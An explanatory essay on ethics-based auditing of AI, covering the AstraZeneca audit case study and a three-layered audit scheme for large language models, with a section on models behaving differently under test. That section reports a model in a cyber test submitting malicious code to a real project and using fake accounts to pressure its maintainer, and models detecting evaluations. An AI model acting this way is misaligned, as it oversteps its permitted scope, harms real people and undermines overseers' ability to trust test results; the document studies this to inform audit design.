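# Jakob Mökander's ethics-based auditing and the three-layered approach to auditing large language models

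## What is an ethics-based audit, and what happened when AstraZeneca had one?

Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured way of checking whether an organisation, or an automated system it runs, behaves consistently with a stated set of ethical principles. Jakob Mökander, then a doctoral student at the Oxford Internet Institute, developed the approach from 2021 with his supervisor, the philosopher of information Luciano Floridi, and several colleagues. In 2023, Mökander and Floridi, with Jonas Schuett and Hannah Rose Kirk, extended it to large language models (neural networks trained on large bodies of text), which they proposed to audit at three levels.

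### Principles without a check

By the early 2020s, governments, companies, universities and NGOs had published many ethical guidelines for AI. Mökander, Morley and colleagues (2021) put the number of organisations at over 75 in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*. The guidelines broadly agreed on five principles: beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (avoiding harm), autonomy, justice and explicability (roughly, that someone can explain how a system works and answer for it).

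These guidelines were voluntary, though, and organisations that adopted them had few tools for turning a word like "justice" into something a third party could verify. That left room for what Floridi had called ethics shopping, in which an organisation picks principles from various sources to justify what it already does. It also left room for bluewashing, in which an organisation makes unsupported claims about its systems to look more ethical than it is.

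The systems at issue are automated decision-making systems (ADMS), which make judgements, such as whom to shortlist for a job or who gets a loan, with little or no human intervention. Mökander and colleagues use a broad definition from the organisation AlgorithmWatch, in which an ADMS comprises the decision model, the code that implements it, the data that the code takes in and the whole setting in which people use it.

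Audits need this breadth partly because a system can cause harm even when its code has no bugs. Mökander (2023), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a doctoral thesis with the same main title as the paper, gives the example of an Amazon recruitment tool that learned from past applicants' CVs. Most of those applicants were men, and the tool marked down CVs containing words associated with women. Someone reading the program line by line might have found no bug. According to evidence that Mökander and colleagues cite, most serious failures come from faults in what people required of the system, and rarely from coding errors. Automation also changes when people can argue about a rule. Recruiters used to apply hiring norms with some discretion, but once those norms are built into software, people have to debate them during design.

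### How the audit is meant to work

Mökander's thesis defines an audit as an independent examination of something to express an opinion on it. "Independent" means that the auditor works outside the ordinary chain of command. The auditor can be a government body, a hired firm or a separate department inside the company. Ethics-based auditing (EBA) is a structured process for assessing whether an entity's past or present behaviour is consistent with relevant principles or norms. The entity may be a person, a department or a technical system.

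Auditors can carry out a compliance audit, which compares the entity with a fixed standard, or a risk audit, in which they ask open-ended questions to find and control risks. Mökander and Axente (2021), in *Ethics-Based Auditing of Automated Decision-Making Systems*, a follow-up with the same main title, count both as EBA as long as the organisation undergoes them voluntarily and aims to show that it keeps to values beyond what the law requires.

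Mökander and colleagues chose the term "ethics-based auditing" because "ethical auditing" could mean auditing conducted in an ethical manner, or the ethical use of algorithms by auditors. "Ethics-based" means only that the standard for the audit comes from ethics.

Mökander and colleagues call EBA a "post-compliance" mechanism because a decision can be legal and still deserve scrutiny. They describe it as soft because no law compels it, and formal because the organisation officially states and documents it. They say explicitly that it should complement legislation, not replace it.

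The organisation may also choose its own principles, because principles conflict, and so do different readings of a single principle. Demographic parity requires a lender to approve the same share of each group, whereas individual fairness requires it to treat similar applicants alike. A lender whose groups of applicants differ in income may have to give up some of one to get the other. Mökander and colleagues thought it naive to suppose that moral philosophers must settle such disputes before anyone builds anything. They accept any coherent and justifiable set of principles, provided that the organisation communicates its choice openly and defends it in public. A company with undemanding principles can therefore pass. They acknowledge that an audit is not good in itself and guarantees no good outcome, and they count on publicity to discourage ethics shopping. That safeguard depends largely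 on whether anyone outside the company gets to see the principles and the audit's result.

EBA also differs from certification, in which a third party issues an official document attesting that someone has reached a certain status or level. An ethics-based audit need not produce such a document, and a company may audit itself for purely internal purposes, though the findings can later support a certificate. Publishing a code of conduct does not amount to EBA either, because the company must also demonstrate that it follows the code.

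Management remains responsible for the systems and has to identify and carry out the steps that make them ethically sound. The auditor verifies management's claims about its processes and systems and makes sure that the records are sufficient to answer a public authority or a person affected by a decision. Auditors should also prompt developers to discuss ethical questions as they work, but they do not tell management how to act on the findings. Regulators monitor organisations on behalf of the government and the people affected by the decisions. They can help by standardising reporting formats, and Mökander and colleagues want them to keep the ultimate power to impose sanctions.

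Mökander and Axente list eleven points in an organisation at which an audit can make a difference, from staff training and ethics boards to the monitoring of a system's outputs. One of them is incentives, where the auditor compares what the company rewards its developers for with its value statement.

The examination should combine three kinds of check. A functionality audit looks at the rationale behind decisions, a code audit at the source code, and an impact audit at the type, severity and prevalence of the effects. For a hiring tool, auditors would ask why the company ranks applicants as it does, read the source code, and tally which applicants the tool rejects. Systems that learn keep changing after release, so impact auditing has to continue for as long as they run.

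From a review of 122 articles and reports, together with existing tools and frameworks, Mökander and colleagues drew seven criteria for an EBA procedure. It should be:

- holistic, treating the ADMS as one part of a larger social and technical setting;
- traceable, with named responsibilities and documented decisions that someone can follow up later;
- accountable, so that unethical behaviour leads to proportionate sanctions;
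- strategic, in that policies, corporate strategy and incentives line up with the stated values;
- dialectic, meaning that auditor and company work through the questions together;
- continuous, with monitoring and reporting of the system's impacts over time;
- a driver of re-design, feeding what the auditor learns into the next version of the system.

The authors called these criteria aspirational and doubted that any procedure would meet them all at once. The same paper lists conceptual, technical, social and institutional constraints on such audits. The criteria and constraints all came from reading, and to Mökander's knowledge nobody had yet published a case study of an organisation going through an ethics-based audit.

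### The AstraZeneca audit

AstraZeneca is a pharmaceutical company based in Cambridge, England, which had over 76,000 employees at the time. It uses AI to look for new drugs, analyse medical images and prioritise reports of adverse events. In November 2020 its board published principles under which its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. Each business area could decide how to put them into practice. For the whole company, AstraZeneca wrote a compliance document and an online playbook, set up a board for high-risk cases and an internal advisory service, and commissioned an outside audit for the fourth quarter of 2021.

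Mökander and Floridi (2022), in *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing*, followed the preparations and the audit over 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, all online because of the pandemic, and read working documents. They also interviewed 18 people for one to two hours each, some more than once. To put people at ease, they did not record the interviews, so the study's quotations come from notes. Mökander had also considered studying a German carmaker, but it planned an audit without an independent third party, and his access there was less certain.

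The auditor was a leading professional services firm, which the study does not name because of a non-disclosure agreement. It reviewed AstraZeneca's overall governance and then looked more closely at selected projects. For both, it relied on interviews with managers and developers and on samples of documentation. It tested no AI systems, and nobody reviewed source code, data sets or model outputs in detail. The audit left out the code and impact auditing in the 2021 design and kept roughly the part of functionality auditing that people can do by asking questions.

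Some of the staff noticed this, and one remarked, "I don't see what this has to do with AI?" Mökander and Floridi defend the procedure by arguing that it needs less access to proprietary material and covers the processes that will shape future systems. They also report that open-ended questions were more useful to the auditors than a yes-or-no checklist would have been. Staff had to work out, for instance, what evidence would show that a system was fair. But they concede that this kind of audit cannot verify any claim about the effects that self-learning systems have over time.

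Even so, the audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly one person's working year. Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2022) explain in *Challenges and Best Practices in Corporate AI Governance*, a shorter account of the same case, that AstraZeneca's own staff worked these hours and that the auditor's fee was extra. Roughly four full-time employees had also worked on AI governance through 2020 and 2021. Drafting the principles took more than six months, and embedding them took another year. During the audit, people in some parts of the company still did not know that the compliance document existed.

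AstraZeneca struggled to decide what to audit because people could not agree on what counted as AI. The internal audit function worried that a narrow definition would miss risks. Some managers and statisticians feared that a broad one would add new procedures to methods the industry had used for years. "We are not doing any AI projects," one manager objected, only large-scale analytics. AstraZeneca got around the dispute by listing examples. The rules do not cover a t-test (a routine comparison of two averages) during data analysis, but they do cover an automated statistical test that sorts patients into different arms of a clinical trial, since it informs decisions about people. Staff then rate each covered system as low, medium or high risk, based on the kinds of risk it poses and how far it decides without human judgement.

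This was workable, but it made it hard to compile a full inventory of the company's AI systems, and without one the auditors depended on the business to pick the projects for close review. That is a considerable weakness in an exercise that assumes the auditors are independent, and Mökander and Floridi mention it only in passing.

Risk also meant different things in different parts of the company. Many employees in research and development (R&D) work directly with patients and patient data, and they thought of harm to patients. Some colleagues with a background in data protection immediately associated "AI ethics" with privacy breaches. In the Commercial function, where sales staff mostly use analytics software as a means to an end, people understood risk in financial or contractual terms. Both accounts of the case recommend adapting risk audits to how each area understands risk, but they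 differ on compliance audits. Mökander and Floridi would make these uniform across business areas, whereas Mökander, Sheth and colleagues warn that regulations vary so much between countries and sectors that one substantive standard for the whole company is not always feasible.

Systems from outside vendors were harder to audit. The compliance document calls for robust and inclusive training data, so the auditors asked how teams had collected and cleaned theirs. Neither AstraZeneca nor the auditors had full access to this information for vendors' systems. "I don't know to be honest. We don't have access to that data," said one participant, who had already asked the external partner for it without success. Mökander and Floridi recommend including ethical criteria in procurement and holding purchased systems to the same requirements as those built in-house. Otherwise, they point out, managers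 could move sensitive projects to a supplier to avoid those requirements.

The clearest benefit came before the auditors reported anything. As the audit approached, managers talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas built governance procedures so they would have something to show. Some interviewees thought this went too far, and one had to remind the team that the aim was to do the right thing, not to get through the audit. The interviewees' accounts make it plausible that the deadline prompted this work, but without a comparable company that skipped the audit, nobody can say how much of the change would have happened anyway.

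Mökander and Floridi conclude that the main difficulties of EBA are those of ordinary corporate governance: harmonising standards, defining the scope, communicating internally and measuring results. They may well be right, but this audit was unlikely to lead to any other conclusion, because the auditors did not examine the models themselves and so would not have run into the difficulty of interpreting them.

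The study has other limits, most of which the researchers state themselves. It describes the challenges of an audit but did not measure any effect on how AI systems behave, so it offers no evidence that any system became fairer or safer. AstraZeneca also paid for Mökander's doctoral studentship. The university administered the money, the researchers told the company that their work would be critical, and they checked what employees told them against other sources. Still, Mökander acknowledges in his thesis that the company had an interest in being associated with research on responsible AI. Three of the five people who wrote the shorter account were AstraZeneca employees who had driven the roll-out.

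### Other auditors, other companies

Mökander and Floridi regard AstraZeneca as highly representative of large firms that have adopted AI principles, such as Google, Microsoft, IBM and BMW. *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing* (2024), by Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez, provides some independent evidence on this. Between April and August 2022, they interviewed 34 people who audit AI ethics at 23 organisations in seven countries. Most of the organisations audited other companies, while five did internal audits. The interviews therefore mainly reflect the views of people who sell audits, whereas the AstraZeneca study mainly reflects those of a company undergoing one.

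The two studies agree closely on the practical obstacles. Schiff and colleagues repeatedly heard of clients that had no basic inventory of their models, no record of where their data came from, and departments that did not talk to one another. "Our clients are nowhere near ready to perform audits," said one auditor in Britain. Governance audits were also common. Ten of the organisations did only those, five audited only algorithms, four did both, and the remaining four sold software. But model testing and risk management were the two most frequent activities across the interviews, and AstraZeneca's audit involved less model testing than many.

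The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed said that organisations most often commissioned audits because of regulation, above all the EU's AI Act, which was then still a proposal. Reputation was the next most common reason. These motives fit less well with the theory of Mökander and colleagues, who had conceived EBA as something organisations do over and above the law. Regulation also shaped the content of the audits, which concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability and largely left other principles aside. Many auditors had no specific measure of success, and several had not thought about the question before the interviewers raised it. Some were also unsure whether their work was really auditing or just consulting, which matters because the method presupposes that auditors are independent.

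These findings describe the private sector in mid-2022, and Schiff and colleagues call their sample a snapshot of a fast-moving field. For the period of AstraZeneca's audit, though, the findings cast doubt on the safeguard that Mökander and colleagues relied on when they let organisations choose their own principles. Auditors almost always wrote a report, but almost entirely for readers inside the client company. AstraZeneca's audit was also for internal decision-makers. The company's principles were public, but outsiders had no audit report to check them against.

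## What does each of the three layers of a language-model audit examine?

AstraZeneca's auditors could ask what each system was for, but the developers of a large language model (LLM) can answer that only in part. A technology provider, such as OpenAI or Google, first trains the model. Other companies, the downstream developers, then adapt it to their own products, sometimes by training it further and sometimes just by writing instructions for it. The same model may be used to translate contracts, write code and screen job applicants, whether or not the provider anticipated these uses.

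In *Auditing Large Language Models*, Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023) argue that the auditing methods of the time were inadequate for LLMs. A functionality audit starts from a system's purpose and an impact audit observes its effects on users, but a newly trained LLM has no single purpose and no users yet. Larger models have also shown abilities that smaller ones lacked, which makes it harder to predict what a new model will do.

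Mökander and colleagues argue that auditors need not wait for a finished product, because a supply chain can have checks at several stages. Some problems start with the provider, for instance in how it collected the training data, and a downstream developer is badly placed to fix them. They cite commercial software that guessed people's gender from photographs and was less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. The providers quickly improved their models once researchers published this, so they could presumably have caught the problem earlier. This is a good reason to audit providers' models, though it does not show how much auditors can learn from a model before it is built into a product.

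### From 126 documents to seven claims

Mökander and colleagues searched five databases, followed citations to material from companies, policymakers and industry associations, and collected 126 documents. They sorted the kinds of audit they found, compared the capabilities of each kind with the problems LLMs pose, and derived seven claims about what an LLM audit needs. They then looked for the smallest set of audits that would satisfy all seven. They refined their draft through over 20 interviews with researchers, professional auditors, AI developers and policymakers. They describe designing such procedures as "an art, not a science", and do not report testing the result on an actual provider.

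| Claim | Design choice |
|---|---|
| 1. Compliance audits alone are not enough, because standards for LLMs had yet to emerge and sector rules do not fit a general model. | Open-ended risk audits of the provider and the model, with compliance checks mainly on products |
| 2. Auditors must be external, because internal ones may collude with management and managers may ignore them. | Independent third-party auditors at every level |
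| 3. Providers and auditors must work together. | Collaborative audits, in which the provider gives access and shares its expertise |
| 4. Auditors must examine the organisation as well as the technology. | A governance audit alongside the technical audits |
| 5. Technical audits need significant changes to work for LLMs. | Separate technical audits of the model and of the products built on it |
| 6. Model audits have a key role in finding and communicating a model's limitations. | A model audit after initial training and before release |
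| 7. Some auditing must continue after release. | Continuous monitoring of products in use |

Claim 3 fits the paper's own evidence least well. Outside researchers with no privileged access exposed the flaw in the gender classifiers, so their audit was adversarial rather than collaborative. Mökander and colleagues accept that adversarial audits can expose harms, but they want audits that also provide assurance, which they think requires the provider's help.

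### The provider

In a governance audit, auditors examine the technology provider as an organisation. Mökander and colleagues assign them at least three tasks. The auditors review whether the provider's management structures and quality controls can catch risks specific to LLMs, since in-house experts may overlook flaws in their own work. They create an audit trail, a dated record of the model's intended purpose, design choices, training data and tests. They also map who is responsible for what, so that someone is accountable for any failure.

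The paper classifies how much auditors may see using a scale by Adriano Koshiyama and colleagues. At the lowest level, which *Towards algorithm auditing* calls process access, auditors cannot query the system and depend on checklists, which may be adequate for low-risk uses. At middle levels they can work with the model itself, and at the highest they see what the developer sees.

Governance auditors need the highest level of access, including to buildings, documents, staff and training data, under nondisclosure agreements. They need it partly for safety, because a provider may have high-risk projects that it prefers not to discuss publicly. The 2023 paper calls this "white-box" access, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses that term for access to the model's weights, architecture and internal activations, and puts source code, training data and internal test results under "outside-the-box"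 access. Both kinds of access were still highly limited in early 2026, and developers decided what outsiders got.

The full report goes to the provider's management and directors. It lists weaknesses and may recommend changes. Auditors can also prepare selected evidence for law enforcers and for downstream developers, who need to know what the model is for and how the provider tested it. The full report usually stays private, yet one benefit that Mökander and colleagues expect from governance audits is that publishing the results prevents companies from covering up bad outcomes.

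Governance auditors can help most with preventing malicious use, by checking the provider's licence terms and its controls on who gets the model. They can also reduce leaks of sensitive information by reviewing how the provider collected and handled its training data. Mökander and colleagues expect governance audits to affect discrimination and misinformation only indirectly, and they rely on the other two layers to address those risks.

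### The model

Model auditors examine the LLM itself, before anyone adapts it for a particular product. They can inspect some features directly, such as whether the training data is complete and consistent, although large datasets are expensive to review. They can also test the model on many possible uses and combine the results using weights. Mökander and colleagues think testing is the more promising way to judge performance.

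They recommend choosing characteristics that meet three criteria. A characteristic should be socially and ethically relevant, meaning that it relates directly to a known risk of LLMs. It should be predictably transferable, so that it affects the products built on the model. And auditors must be able to measure it with the tools they have. The paper offers four examples, with tests that were current in 2023:

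- Performance is how well the model does on various tasks. GLUE combined several language tasks into one score, and SuperGLUE and BIG-bench were harder successors.
- Robustness is how well it copes with unexpected prompts. AdvGLUE measured how easily deliberate attacks could trip it up.
- Information security is how hard it is to extract the training data, which may include names and social security numbers. A metric called exposure estimates how far the model has memorised rare sequences, but auditors need the training data to use it.
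- Truthfulness is how well the model separates the real world from merely plausible ones. The suggested test was TruthfulQA.

Discrimination is deliberately left off the list. Auditors can find bias in training data, but what counts as unjust discrimination depends on the context and jurisdiction, which aren't set until the model is used in a product.

For this layer, auditors need a developer's access to the model and its training data, but not to the company's internal processes. The provider uses their findings to retrain the model and write licence terms that rule out unsuitable uses. Downstream developers get an account of the model's limitations, for example in an interactive model card (a documentation page that lets readers try the model).

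Newer tests have replaced the performance tests of 2023. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, combines nine of them in its main index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In one, AA-Briefcase, models work as agents on long business tasks and must produce spreadsheets, presentations and memos. These newer tests are closer to what products do, but they don't test any particular product.

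### What a truthfulness score tells an auditor

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) is a good example of how much an auditor can learn from a model-level score. It contains 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and finance, that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck. The best model at the time answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for the person who served as the human baseline.

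"No comment" counts as truthful because it asserts nothing false, so a model could score 100% by declining every question. Lin and colleagues therefore also counted answers that were both true and informative. These made up 21% of the best model's answers and 87% of the person's.

An auditor can learn from a high score that a model resists many popular misconceptions, but not much about whether a product built on that model will summarise a job applicant's CV correctly. Lin and colleagues warn that a strong result does not imply truthfulness in a specialised domain. They also did not collect their questions from a deployed system, so the score may over- or underestimate how truthful such a system is. A poor score is more informative because it indicates a lack of robustness.

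Even the narrower reading is now less certain. In the original multiple-choice version, a model could do well by spotting the odd answer out. In 2025, Lin and colleagues replaced it with a choice between one correct and one incorrect answer (*New improved multiple choice TruthfulQA*). They found that models performed similarly on both versions, so past scores were probably not much inflated.

In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the wording of TruthfulQA's answers, such as length, hedging and the number of negations. Without access to the questions, it distinguished correct from incorrect answers 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Negations helped most, and Namjoo and colleagues acknowledge that "no" is often the right response to a misconception. They did not show that LLMs use this shortcut, but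 the result raises the question of construct validity, or whether the score measures truthfulness at all. They have released a cleaned set of 476 pairs. *HalluLens* (2025) also notes that some of TruthfulQA's reference answers are wrong or out of date.

Newer tests measure knowledge and caution separately. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from October 2026, reports accuracy, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It also reports a net score that rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, but not refusals. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy at 68%, Gemini 4 Argon the lowest hallucination rate at 4%, and Gemini 4 Carbon the best net score at 54 on a scale from −100 to 100. Which of them is the most reliable depends on whether a wrong answer or no answer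 is worse for the product.

### The product

An application audit covers a product built on an LLM and has two parts. One is the functionality audit, in which auditors ask whether the product's purpose is legal and ethical. If it is not, the product should stay off the market, however good the model is. Auditors also check that the purpose fits the provider's intended uses for the model, that the design accounts for the model's known limitations, and that the developer does not overstate what the product can do.

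In the impact audit, auditors examine how a product's outputs affect users, social groups and the environment, without considering its purpose or design. Before release, they can test the product in a sandbox (a test environment that imitates real use) or work through plausible scenarios. Real use often differs from both, so monitoring has to continue after release. Someone can review the outputs at intervals, or software can raise an alarm when they leave a set range. Interviews with users may reveal problems that don't show up in the numbers. If the effects are unacceptable, the developer must redesign the product or withdraw it.

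Mökander and colleagues think that auditors typically need little access here. Auditors can study how outputs vary with inputs using only those inputs and outputs, and they can often do legal checks using public information and the product's instructions. The results should be public, at least in summary, so that outsiders can put pressure on the company.

### A hiring assistant, as an invented example

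Suppose a software company builds a hiring assistant on another firm's LLM. The assistant reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview, and a recruiter makes the final choice. All the findings and applicant numbers below are also invented.

The governance auditors might discover that the LLM's provider never decided whether hiring was an acceptable use, and that nobody there handles complaints from downstream developers. The model auditors might find that the LLM tends to fill gaps in a document with invented details, which in a CV could include a degree the applicant does not have. The application auditors would check whether the software company knew of this weakness and guarded against it. If the company advertised the assistant as unbiased, they would also ask for evidence. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) summarises earlier research which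 found that such claims by vendors are often unsubstantiated.

For the impact audit, they compare two groups of applicants. The assistant recommended 60 of 200 people in group A and 36 of 180 in group B:

- selection rate for group A: 60 / 200 = 30%
- selection rate for group B: 36 / 180 = 20%
- ratio of the two rates: 20 / 30 ≈ 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US employment regulation, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The assistant would have had to recommend at least 44 people from group B to avoid it. The gap is also unlikely to be a fluke, since one at least this large would occur only about one time in 40 if both groups had the same chance of selection.

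So the auditors have good reason to investigate, but they do not yet know what explains the ratio. Perhaps more people in group A had a licence that the job requires, or group B mostly applied for the posts with the fewest openings. Or the assistant may mark applicants down for career breaks that have no bearing on the work. The ratio is 0.67 in every case, but an employer could defend the first much more easily than the last. Even with a ratio of 1, the assistant could still be picking the wrong people within each group.

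Even with all the facts, the auditors would have to choose a standard of fairness. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) recall the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica objected that the tool's false alarms fell unequally on Black defendants. The developer used the same data to argue that the tool was fair by another measure, calibration, under which a given score means the same risk for each group.

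Auditors can isolate the effect of group membership by submitting pairs of CVs that differ only in a signal such as the applicant's name. Gao, Jiang and Yan's *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used paired résumés to test 14 LLMs, with 24,024 paired postings for each, and found that the direction of the bias had reversed between model generations. An audit of the hiring assistant could therefore be out of date as soon as the software company switched to a newer model. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) suggests that the direction may also depend on how the developer frames the task and how the employer words the job advert, neither of which model auditors see.

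The recruiter's final say is a weak safeguard against the model's bias. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* cites an experiment in which 528 people screened résumés with help from simulated AI that was racially biased. They followed its recommendations up to 90% of the time, even when the bias was moderate. The auditors should therefore also count whom the employer interviews.

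They can calculate the 0.67 from inputs and outputs alone but may well need more access to explain it. *Systematizing Audit in Algorithmic Recruitment* (Kazim, Koshiyama and colleagues, 2021) recommends a high level of access for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring. That seems the better advice here, since the cause could be the software company's instructions to the model or the model itself.

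### Linking the audits, and deciding which to require

Mökander and colleagues want the output logs from application audits to go back to the provider, which can then retrain the LLM and correct its model card if the cause of a problem lies in the model. Governance auditors check that the provider has a procedure for using this feedback. Application auditors also need the provider's list of intended uses and the model auditors' account of the model's limitations. Different organisations can carry out the three audits, which require different skills, but Mökander and colleagues do not specify which organisations these should be.

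Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every provider but use application audits more selectively. They do not defend this split at length, but their reasoning elsewhere in the paper is practical. In 2023, only a few organisations could train and release an LLM, while many built products on one. They acknowledge that cheaper training or more open-source models would weaken the case for governance audits. They give no rule for choosing which products to audit, and in their conclusion they urge providers to demand application audits as a condition of using their models, which would make the third layer nearly universal.

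The choice matters because, they argue, discrimination is best assessed at the application level. If nobody selected the hiring assistant for an audit, its LLM and the provider could each pass their obligatory audit while the assistant kept recommending candidates from group B at two-thirds of group A's rate.

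## What can these audits not establish?

Auditing the hiring assistant, its LLM and the provider would still leave some questions open. In 2021, Mökander, Morley and colleagues sorted the constraints on EBA into four groups: conceptual, technical, economic and social, and organisational and institutional. The 2023 paper by Mökander, Schuett and colleagues lists three limits: auditors lack good measures for concepts like truthfulness, no institutions are yet in place to carry out the audits, and some risks cannot be addressed through the technology at all. The 2021 constraints also include systems behaving differently when tested and auditors lacking access to the information they need, neither of which is among the three limits in the 2023 paper.

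### Measuring the wrong thing

Tests other than TruthfulQA also have problems with construct validity, which is whether a score captures the intended concept. AdvGLUE measures robustness only against deliberate attacks, whereas group robustness compares a model's performance across sections of the population. A model could resist attacks well and still misread CVs from a small minority, so readers learn little from the word "robust" in an audit report unless the auditor names the measure.

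Audits have trouble establishing that a tool is fair, partly because definitions of fairness can conflict mathematically. Suppose that 100 people apply from each of two groups, and that 50 are qualified in group A but only 30 in group B. A tool that selects exactly the qualified people gives each of them the same chance, which satisfies equality of opportunity. But it selects 50% of group A and 30% of group B, so it fails demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates. To select 40 people from each group, it would have to reject at least 10 qualified people in A and accept at least 10 unqualified people in B. Better software would not help, because the tool already identifies every qualified person correctly. Mökander, Morley and colleagues found more than six definitions of fairness in the literature, and they warn that meeting one can increase discrimination according to another.

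Audits also face Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If an employer will only buy a hiring assistant whose selection rates are nearly equal, the developer can meet that target by adding a few more people from group B to the list, without removing the unfair penalty for career breaks.

Mökander and colleagues again argue that auditors need not wait for philosophers to agree on definitions. Courts decide what is true using workable definitions, and auditors can do the same if they state their measures openly and keep improving them. The 2021 paper suggests that auditors assess whether a company has identified and explained its trade-offs, since an audit cannot guarantee that the company struck the right balance. This is convincing for fairness, where the choice is a value judgement that outsiders can dispute once they know about it,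 but less so for construct validity, because a company can be completely open about a test that doesn't measure what everyone thinks it does.

### Behaving well for the auditor

Mökander, Morley and colleagues also warn that a system may behave differently in real use than in the laboratory, and may even trick its auditor. Their example is Volkswagen, which installed software that manipulated its cars' exhaust gases during emissions tests. Volkswagen did this deliberately, but an LLM may learn to tell tests from ordinary use without anyone intending it.

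*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a 2026 study of six models, reports that a simple classifier could tell test prompts from ordinary ones using only the models' internal activity. Given a random prompt of each kind, it would rank the two correctly more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. This does not show that the models behave differently when tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently during one as separate questions. It also examines whether some models merely react to a test's format. Its central claim is that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness they concern.

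The most detailed evidence comes from a July 2026 test in which the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, asked Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. In its reasoning, the model often described the maintainer as simulated. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) notes that no real-world harm resulted.

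Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed this run in a simulation without internet access. They edited the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during long tasks, adding up to 16 pieces of information that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. With about four of these added, the model usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue the task, it attacked in every run they observed, even with all 16 added. They then added a section with instructions not to attack, and the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models they tested, including Mythos 5, frequently attacked in situations where the models themselves answered that an attack would harm real people.

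An auditor who only questioned these models would therefore have received mostly reassuring answers. The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, behaved better, but Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because its reasoning more often raised the possibility of an alignment test. They excluded GPT-6 Astra from the comparison because it recognised the simulation too often.

Auditors cannot discount every good result by the same amount, because a model's belief that it is being tested can make its behaviour worse or better. Mythos 5 treated real people as part of a test and attacked them, whereas models that suspected an alignment test generally held back. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. UK AISI acknowledges that its sabotage tests might miss a sophisticated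 model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success. The 2021 proposal for dealing with differences between laboratory and real-world behaviour was to keep auditing systems in live use. This helps, but auditors would still find some harm only after it has happened.

### Who audits, and who pays?

The 2023 paper does not settle who should carry out the audits or how to ensure that anyone acts on the results. Mökander and colleagues write that an audit is only as good as the institution delivering it, but a few sentences later they write that the effectiveness of their approach does not depend on institutional design. These claims contradict each other, and they return to the first in their conclusion.

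"Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" lists five possible arrangements, each with a precedent, but compares only the first two in detail. The entries below for the other three are mostly inferred from how each body is funded.

| Arrangement | Independence | Expertise | Incentives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private firm, like an accounting firm | Weak, since the provider chooses and pays it | Can adapt quickly to new technology | Competition rewards innovation, but a harsh report may lose the client |
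| Government agency, like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Strong towards companies | Often short of specialist staff | Uniform reviews, but possibly slow ones that hold back innovation |
| Industry body, like the British Safety Council | Runs its own operations, but members pay | Can draw on members' engineers | Needs credibility, but also needs members to stay |
| Non-profit, like the Rainforest Alliance | Strong if its donors are not providers | Depends on its funding | Answers to donors and may choose topics that interest them |
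| International organisation, like the International Atomic Energy Agency | Strong towards companies, weaker towards member states | Can recruit from many countries | Wider legitimacy, but has to keep governments on board |

An audit's reliability depends heavily on who picks and pays the auditor. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) collects evidence from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors were more accurate when they were paid from a common pool than by the firm they inspected. Car owners who can choose their own inspector pick lenient ones. An analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient with places they had inspected before. Mökander and colleagues urge providers to set up and fund an industry body. That body could copy part of the common-pool design by assigning auditors itself and paying them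 from members' fees, although in the trial the government distributed the money. The 2021 paper had favoured a public regulator overseeing both companies and auditors.

Government bodies have failed too. Raji and colleagues point out that the US standards agency NIST did not measure demographic differences in its regular tests of facial recognition until outside researchers exposed the problem. Audits are also expensive, and Mökander, Morley and colleagues expect the cost to fall hardest on smaller companies. They fear that companies will move to countries with weaker rules if governments do not coordinate, and this risk is the best argument for an international organisation.

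The accounting scholar Michael Power described a more general danger in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors often check an organisation's control systems instead of the work itself. The organisation learns to produce the records they want, and people are reassured by a procedure that may reveal little. The AstraZeneca audit was exposed to this danger because it relied on interviews and documents and tested no AI system.

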